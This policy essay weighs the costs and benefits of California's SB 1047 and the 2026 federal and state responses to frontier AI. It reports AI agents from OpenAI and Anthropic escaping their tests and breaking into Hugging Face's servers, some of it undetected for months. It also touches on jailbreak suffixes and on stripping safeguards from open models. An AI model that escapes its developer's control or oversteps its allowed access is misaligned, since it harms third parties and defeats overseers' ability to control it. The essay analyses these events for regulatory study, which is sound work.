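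*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade association Chamber of Progress, also predicted that developers would leave the state. Its strongest complaints were that companies had to certify a model's safety before testing it and had to do so under penalty of perjury. The legislature removed both requirements. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that the final standard, reasonable care, already applied to AI developers under ordinary negligence law. To that extent, the bill spelled out a legal risk that companies already faced.

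Peter Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, defended SB 1047 and a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He argued that few startups have nine-figure computing budgets, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. Both bills let the company choose its own precautions, ruled out private lawsuits and capped the penalties. Salib thought that many of the objections, such as those about vague terms and overstretched officials, would apply to any law.

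Salib is persuasive about the cost of the plan itself, but less so about the cost of uncertainty. A company that must take reasonable care against a kind of disaster nobody has seen has to guess what a court would accept, and a cautious company might delay or cancel a release. SB 1047's cap on penalties did not apply to damages. No one has credibly estimated the cost of that caution, which might have been more than everything in the table.

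Many opponents wanted lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI instead, but that can be far more expensive because many more businesses use AI than train it. Rinehart reports an official estimate that proposed California privacy rules, which would let people opt out of some automated decisions, would cost businesses about $835 million in the first year. By comparison, the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours come to about $500,000 at a lawyer's wage. A Texas bill would have required risk plans from companies using AI in decisions about jobs or loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it might have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad.

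### Licensing

The licensing proposals of 2023 came without official cost estimates. The closest comparison is a ballot initiative that the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January. The initiative would create a commission that would certify frontier AI companies every year and could delay some increases in their systems' capabilities. The office expects it to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would pay through fees, penalties and an annual charge of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. By contrast, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year, mainly on eight staff, to enforce a draft of SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 53*, 2025).

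Even tens of millions of dollars is a small sum for this industry, and the delay would probably cost more. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Anderljung and Korinek cited, the frontier moves this far while a company waits for its permit:

three months: 4.2^(3/12) ≈ 1.4 times the compute

six months: 4.2^(6/12) ≈ 2 times the compute

If a developer waited six months to release a model and its foreign rivals did not wait, the model would compete with others trained on twice as much compute. If every developer waited, none would fall behind, but the public would get each improvement six months late. Some of this delay would have happened without the rules, since OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4.

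Licensing also favours established companies. A plan that costs $3.4 million is a minor expense for a developer with a $100 million training run, but takes a third of the budget of one with $10 million. SB 1047 exempted the smaller developer, but the Center for AI Policy's first draft did not, unless the developer qualified for a fast track. *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, similarly found in a simulation that compliance costs cut into startups' operating margins far more than those of technology giants, though the simulation drew on the experience of a self-driving company. Under a licensing rule, a newcomer must also raise and spend its money before it knows whether it may sell its product.

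### Open-weight models

The Center for AI Policy's first draft and the Center for AI Safety's comment both proposed rules that would have covered Llama 2, and either set of rules might have kept its larger versions from the public. One critic found 3,276 results for Llama 2 on Hugging Face. Many were probably copies or slight variations, and nobody appears to have estimated what the distinct products were worth.

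Some of the lost work would have been safety research. In 2023 researchers found a way to generate strings of nonsense text that make a chatbot ignore its safeguards. The method uses a model's weights to find these strings, so the researchers needed open models to develop it, but the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Encina Advisors cites this result as evidence that developers could not vouch for their models, but some of the 2023 proposals would have made the discovery harder. Researchers would still have had weaker models to study. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained its largest Pythia model with about 2 × 10^22 operations, well below even the Center for AI Safety's threshold.

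SB 1047 would not have applied to Llama 2, so the harm to open development would have come from later models that companies might have decided not to release. In a letter to Senator Wiener, Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued with EleutherAI and Hugging Face that parts of the bill would "directly harm the research, academic, and small business communities" that depend on open-source technology. They objected to a duty to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance that even modified copies of a model were safe. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't give an assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

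The legislature then replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but Mozilla still objected after the bill passed. Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open release harder if a jury might think it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. That was a real possibility, because people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Llama 3.1 405B had reached 38 percent of the compute threshold, so Meta would soon have had to decide whether to take the risk. If it had stopped releasing its best models, researchers and small companies would have borne most of the loss, which no compliance budget would have included.

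### Evidence from the laws now in force

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* lists the basic European duties: technical documentation, a public summary of the training data and a policy for respecting copyright. Neither California nor the EU seems to have published a measurement of what developers spend to comply. The Assembly's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers only what the state would spend.

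There is also no clear public case of a developer delaying or withdrawing a frontier model because of either law. This is weak evidence, since companies rarely announce products they decided not to launch. But the Californian industry has not shut down. Anthropic gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI was still releasing new versions of GPT-5.6 in August.

These releases count against the general claim that a state safety law will drive developers away. They don't directly test the predictions about SB 1047, which was stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that lets developers choose their own standards. Lawmakers weakened it further to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million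 to $500 million, according to the committee's final *SB 53* analysis. If SB 53 has cost little, that is partly because of the opposition to SB 1047.

### When a rule pays for itself

Whether a cost is worth paying depends on what it buys. In its simplest form, a rule pays if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of a catastrophe over some period, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and C is the cost of the rule over the same period. All the figures that follow are illustrative. With p at 1 percent, r at 20 percent and L at $500 million, the smallest amount of damage that SB 1047 counted as a critical harm, the benefit is

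0.01 × 0.2 × $500 million = $1 million

The table keeps r at 20 percent and varies the other two. A $10 billion loss is equivalent to about 1,000 deaths if each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. A $1 trillion loss would be a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | L = $500 million | L = $10 billion | L = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 million | $2 million | $200 million |
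| 1% | $1 million | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 10% | $10 million | $200 million | $20 billion |

If five developers each spent $3.4 million a year on a safety plan, C would be $17 million. The rule would then break even if the yearly chance of a disaster were 17 percent for the smallest loss, 0.85 percent for the middle one or about 1 in 12,000 for the largest. A licensing system whose delays cost the public $1 billion a year would break even at a yearly chance of 50 percent for the $10 billion disaster or 0.5 percent for the $1 trillion one.

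So a safety plan isn't worth its cost if it guards only against a single $500 million cyberattack, but it is if it guards against even a remote chance of a pandemic. People who disagree about such a rule disagree much more about p than about C, and their estimates of p may differ a thousandfold. For a model like GPT-4, p was probably tiny. If the model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the plan's expected benefit was $2 million, less than the plan would have cost. The same plan could still pay for itself with a successor model that had a higher p.

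If leading companies already did most of what SB 1047 required, the law would have cost them little extra but also removed little extra risk. Supporters who use the companies' existing practice to lower C must also account for that practice when they calculate r. The law would have made the most difference to a company that was doing less than the bill required, or that might have dropped its tests when a rival got ahead.

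A rule can also increase risk, which makes r negative. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate its break-in after commercial models refused its requests. A rule that kept capable open models off the market would have left the company with worse tools.

### What a negative test is worth

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dean Ball said of the veto of SB 1047 that "we didn't lose that much". He added that "we know that there have not been any catastrophic incidents" that the bill would have prevented. This is reasonable as an account of disasters, but it leaves out the value of what the state would have learned.

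A test that finds no danger is worth paying for if the result changes what someone does. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 provided a baseline that made the change visible in mid-2025, when the company could no longer rule out that a newer product would give serious help with causing biological harm. OpenAI ran that study voluntarily, so the benefit of a law would have been comparable results from companies that might not otherwise have tested their models or published what they found.

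A study that finds no danger can also save money. If one company spends $4.3 million on a large study and finds its model safe, and the law then excuses five weaker models from duties that cost $3.4 million each, the study has saved the industry $17 million. The first draft of SB 1047 had an exemption of this kind, but the final bill did not. Under the final bill, a reassuring result would have given its developer some protection in court but would not have reduced anyone else's duties, so the complaint that companies would have paid for nothing is closer to right. Mozilla and its partners asked for a law that would respond to evidence of safety, writing that as AI proves not to cause critical harms, "regulators should quickly follow suit".

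Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now. They warn that a law covering only models with known dangerous abilities would defeat this purpose, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Officials and auditors also need practice. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, argued for passing rules a little early, watching how they work and improving them each year, as a technology company does with a product. Models that turn out to be harmless are good for practice because a regulator's mistakes with them do little damage. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent AI companies a mandatory survey under the Biden order, and that September it proposed its regular reporting rule. Trump revoked the order four months later. In California, legislators working on SB 53 put off the first audits until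 2030 because the AI auditing industry was so young, then dropped them. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. The first ones might have been poor, but auditors would by now have some experience.

### Locking in the wrong rule

Wiblin himself acknowledged an objection to starting early, which is that governments tend to leave rules alone once they are in place. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to react to problems and find it very hard to act ahead of them. He feared that society would lock itself into a bad course, and told 80,000 Hours that governments can do small things now but should not take "big ambitious steps" before they understand the technology. One of his examples was continual learning, in which a model picks up new skills while people are using it. If developers achieve this by giving the model a much larger working memory, existing rules might still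 fit. If the model instead changes its own weights as it works, a test before release would reveal little about the system people are using a month later.

Open-weight models were another example. Ball thinks they may keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, but he admits that they might turn out to be "terrible". A law that suppressed them in 2023 would have settled the matter before anyone knew whether they were good or bad, and by the time people found out, the companies and researchers who built them might have moved on to other work.

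SB 1047 partly supports his worry. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, within about a month of the bill's last major amendments. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. If Newsom had signed the bill, California would have started with a threshold that already excluded some of the models it was meant to cover, and no state agency could have changed that threshold before 2027.

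But the veto did not lead to a better threshold. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 operations, which Ball says he tried and failed to remove. An early draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but the legislature removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents, which made the law harder to correct. California did improve the law in the extra year by adding the $500 million revenue condition, which moves it partway towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by how much they spend on AI research.

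Lock-in matters more when people would resist a change. Few people would fight to keep a quarterly report to the Commerce Department, and Trump ended the requirement by signing an order. But a licence is worth money to the companies that hold one because it keeps competitors out, so they would have a reason to defend licensing even after it stopped making anyone safer.

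## Did waiting for evidence leave time to act?

In 2026, federal and state officials acted within months of learning how well new AI models could break into computers, and before any catastrophe. Dean Ball had predicted this in 2024, when he argued that California could safely reject SB 1047 and wait for evidence. But by June 2026, Ball thought the federal government had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. In September, Governor Newsom asked his agencies how California could adopt parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

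The argument against early rules depends on whether waiting was safe. A safety plan may not be worth its cost for a model like GPT-4, but lawmakers could still have good reason to require one early if waiting would leave too little time to write the rule before a dangerous successor arrived.

### Ball's case for waiting

Supporters of SB 1047 said that by the time models were clearly dangerous, it would be too late to regulate them. In Hyperdimensional, Ball replied that anyone who said this had to believe three things at once:

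1. Models will leap from being unable to cause much harm to being able to cause catastrophes of the kind SB 1047 described.
2. These models will be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap the most believable of the three. He could think of four ways dangerous models might end up uncontrolled. He needed his critics to believe in only one, but he thought each was unlikely.

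- A frontier model might have open weights from the start. Its developer would have to spend billions of dollars and then give away something catastrophic, which Ball thought only "something of an open source jihadi" would do.
- A company with a closed model might control it poorly. Ball answered that such companies can watch their customers and cut them off, and that jailbreaking leaves a pattern of activity they can detect. He admitted that there were no good statistics on how quickly they notice misuse.
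- Meta or another open-weight developer might release an equally dangerous model soon afterwards. Ball thought Meta had tested Llama 3.1 seriously and would probably let the government test its next models.
- A hostile group or state might train its own. Ball thought few groups could afford to, and that Hamas would not care whether California's Attorney General took it to court.

He found it even harder to believe that governments would do nothing. During the pandemic, the federal government had taken control of much of daily life within weeks. He wrote that the Defense Production Act would let it seize every leading laboratory's computers, intellectual property and even office furniture. And California's legislature had advanced SB 1047 without evidence of catastrophic risk, so it would surely act once it had some.

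### Are all three beliefs needed?

A sudden leap would leave the least time, but slow progress can be dangerous too if lawmakers are slower. Waiting works only if

time from clear evidence to catastrophe > time to notice the evidence + time to agree on a rule + time to put it into effect

California's legislature took almost seven months to pass SB 1047 after Senator Wiener introduced it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect almost 14 months after it adopted the AI Act. Ordinary lawmaking can therefore use up most of Ball's 6 to 18 months, even when nobody is indifferent. A president can act faster but has less time to work out what the rule should be.

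Ball's list of four routes to uncontrolled models also omits some. Someone might steal a closed model's weights, or a company might lose control of its own agents during a test. Ball defended closed developers by pointing out that they can monitor their customers, but that doesn't help when no customer is involved.

Indifference is the least necessary of the three, because an alarmed government may still be too slow, restrict the wrong model or have nobody who can judge the evidence. Officials with the power to seize a laboratory's computers could stop its work, but that power would not help them judge which models were safe to release.

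Nor does anyone have to *believe* that all this will happen, since people take precautions against risks they consider unlikely. Suppose someone puts the chance of a leap at 50 percent, of lost control at 30 percent and of indifference at 10 percent. The chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5 percent

If a slow or clumsy response would be just as bad, and has a 60 percent chance, the result is

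0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 9 percent

These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes the three are independent, although a sudden leap would make both lost control and a late response more likely. Even so, 1.5 percent over 18 months is about 1 percent a year. Under the earlier cost-benefit assumptions, five developers' safety plans would break even if the chance of a $10 billion disaster were 0.85 percent a year. Someone could therefore think Ball was probably right and still want the plans.

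### The conditions in 2026

| What Ball said his critics had to believe | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models leap to catastrophic ability | A large jump in hacking ability, but no catastrophe |
| Frontier models have open weights from the start | No; the leading models were closed |
| Closed developers control their models poorly | Yes, during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Open-weight developers soon release catastrophic models | Not so far; their models were some months behind |
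| A hostile group or state trains its own | No known case |
| Governments stay indifferent | No |

Ball's rule required only one failure of control, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents met that condition. His remaining conditions were the size of the harm and the response of governments.

### The federal scramble

In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking and limited access to it. This gave officials some warning, but only because one company chose to restrict its model.

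The White House prepared an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models before release. It planned a signing for 21 May but cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning, concerned that voluntary review could harden into licensing. The two law professors thought that cancelling the order made licensing more likely. Without an agreed process, they wrote, a frightened White House would respond to the first serious threat with whatever it could put together quickly, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

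President Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The cancelled draft had allowed up to 90. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The clause doesn't affect any powers that agencies have under other laws, so it is narrower than the ban Defense One described.

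Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5 for the general public, on 9 June. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reported that it was offline by 12 June, after the department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly later that month, but limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release.

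Bailey (2026) observed in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the government had still not officially explained why it imposed or lifted the restrictions. Anonymous officials pointed to a method Amazon had found for getting around Fable's safeguards, but the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. If that was the reason, officials reacted to an old flaw because it appeared in a stronger model. That might be sensible, but they never gave that explanation.

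Some of the confusion was avoidable. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* noted that the Biden order's reporting duties, which Trump had scrapped, had covered tests of whether users could jailbreak a model. When the dispute over Fable began, the government and the industry had not agreed how to judge a jailbreak's severity, and one source thought that such a standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, had a budget of $15 million, but one think tank estimated that it needed $84 million a year.

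OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, but companies still had good reason to cooperate after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### Ball's verdict in 2026

Ball, among the harshest critics of this process, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary programme had become a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence, and that officials would refuse every request to release a powerful model until they had a standard they trusted.

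He thought this delay was harmful. Developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up, so each lost week matters. They also need large numbers of people to use a model before they can learn which safeguards work and which merely get in the way. And he feared that if the government chose who could use the best models, it would choose people who already had power.

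Ball wrote that the administration was right to act and that its security concerns were serious. He blamed officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year "singing a lullaby" about the risks, and offered a "mea culpa" for not having opposed them more forcefully when he worked in the White House. Seven months earlier, a leaked draft order had called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion".

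In 2024 Ball expected the federal AI Safety Institute to test the next generation of models. By June 2026, he said, the centre that now did this work had lost a new director within days of hiring him, and the rest of its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. Ball had argued for waiting on the assumption that officials would use the time to prepare, but the federal government largely did not.

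Ball proposed that Congress turn the state transparency laws into a federal one, and that the government certify private auditors to check whether laboratories followed their own safety plans. He preferred to regulate companies rather than individual models, partly because any compute threshold soon goes out of date. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he said the proposal was his own.

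The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion from the political left. It conceded that the restrictions on Mythos might have been legitimate, but objected that a president could use secret rules to punish a company he disliked or help one he favoured. It called the requirements of the Biden order, which opponents had attacked as an overreach, small by comparison. After that order was repealed, the industry faced a less predictable form of control.

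### From the secret framework to the accord

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked the president to publish it.

On 29 September Trump signed a public agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

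The accord had no public timetable for these steps until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. A Reuters report, carried as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
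- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

These commitments respond directly to the break-ins of the summer. But a company that misses a date breaks a promise and not a law.

### California's reporting gap

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The incident was one of the most serious known cases of AI agents escaping their developer's control, but state officials said it fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law counts loss of control of a model as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

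Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cites the break-ins, some of which had gone undetected for months, and "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons", but gives no details of those attempts. The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to the law. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that some of these changes came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, and that he had raised the possibility of a special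 legislative session.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | What Newsom asked about in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the copies they control | No requirement | A "kill switch", which outside experts would keep checking |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement | Independent experts based in the laboratories of large developers |
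| Safety plans | Published in redacted form; full copy to the Attorney General on request | Published | Outside experts would verify them |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases | A wider definition that includes loss of control |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No prohibition | Not mentioned |

The order would revive SB 1047's shutdown duty and outside audits in stronger forms, since the bill did not require auditors to work inside the laboratories or keep testing the shutdown switch. The order does not mention the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases or its penalties tied to the cost of computing. It also imposes nothing on developers yet, because it only calls for an assessment of whether the changes would be feasible and effective.

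Newsom can fairly say that the evidence changed. In 2024 he complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis, and two years later he could point to real incidents. But he also objected in 2024 that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He now wants to inspect the developers covered by SB 53, which uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations.

### How well Ball's prediction held up

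Ball was right that governments would act, and they did so without a catastrophe. Trump signed the June order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In July, Illinois passed what Bailey described as the first state law requiring outside audits of AI models. In September, California created a system for certifying independent auditors, much like the one Ball had proposed. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, drafted a bill that Ball thought was close to his own plan.

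Some of the new measures also fit the evidence better than anything from 2024. Few people writing rules then would have thought to ask how a company keeps its agents inside a test. The accord addresses that question, and Newsom's order would close a gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. In these cases, lawmakers could target real dangers, as Ball had said they would be able to if they waited.

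Yet the government's treatment of Fable was harsher than anything in SB 1047. The bill would have let a developer make the first judgement about its own model, under a published standard. In June 2026 a private letter led Anthropic to withdraw a model from all its users within days. But the voluntary accord is weaker than the bill. SB 1047 would have required outside audits from the start of 2026, a year before the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

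Although there was no catastrophe, the first real harm came before the rules meant to deal with it, and no government measure had kept it small. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face in July, the federal framework was unfinished and SB 53 did not require a report. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April, the month the company announced Mythos.

Waiting left time to respond to a minor harm. Nobody can tell from one year whether it would have left time to prevent a major one. The record counts against Ball's hope that evidence would lead a better-suited government to pass a better law. Eight months after Mythos, Congress had not passed such a law, and the federal government had relied on export controls, secret criteria and promises from companies.

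That failure doesn't prove that legislators should have passed strict rules in 2023, since licensing GPT-4 would not have taught officials how to judge Fable. But a government that plans to wait for evidence has to fund the work of gathering it. Reporting duties, staff to test models and an agreed way to measure jailbreaks would have helped, and they were among the cheapest measures available.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

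We can only say what would likely have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024 and no court or act of Congress had blocked it.

The bill might not have applied to the models involved. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the research model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. If training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had no duties for it under the bill.

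Even if it did qualify, the duty to assess the model before release and the ban on unreasonably risky releases would not have stopped the incident, because neither applied to a model under evaluation.

The duties that began before training would have required OpenAI to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. A good protocol might have required stronger barriers around tests of hacking ability, but OpenAI would have written the protocol itself, and it believed its agents were already offline. Anthropic made a similar mistake about its own tests. A shutdown switch would have helped little while nobody knew the agents had escaped. An outside auditor might have noticed the weak barriers if the first audit had examined them before July.

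SB 1047 would most likely have made a difference to reporting. Unlike SB 53, it did not require an injury. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could have argued about whether the break-in did so, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to conclude that it had nothing to report.

Even then, the 72 hours would have started when OpenAI knew, or had good reason to believe, that an incident had happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. An earlier warning would have been far more useful. A company with a legal duty to report might have trained its staff to pass on signs like those one OpenAI team noticed in late May, though the staff might still have missed the significance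 of those signs.

SB 1047 would also have given the state a clearer basis for penalties. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, without the bill in place, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the break-in. Under the bill, Bonta could have asked whether OpenAI had followed its own written protocol, and he would have had the right to see the protocol's full text before anything went wrong.
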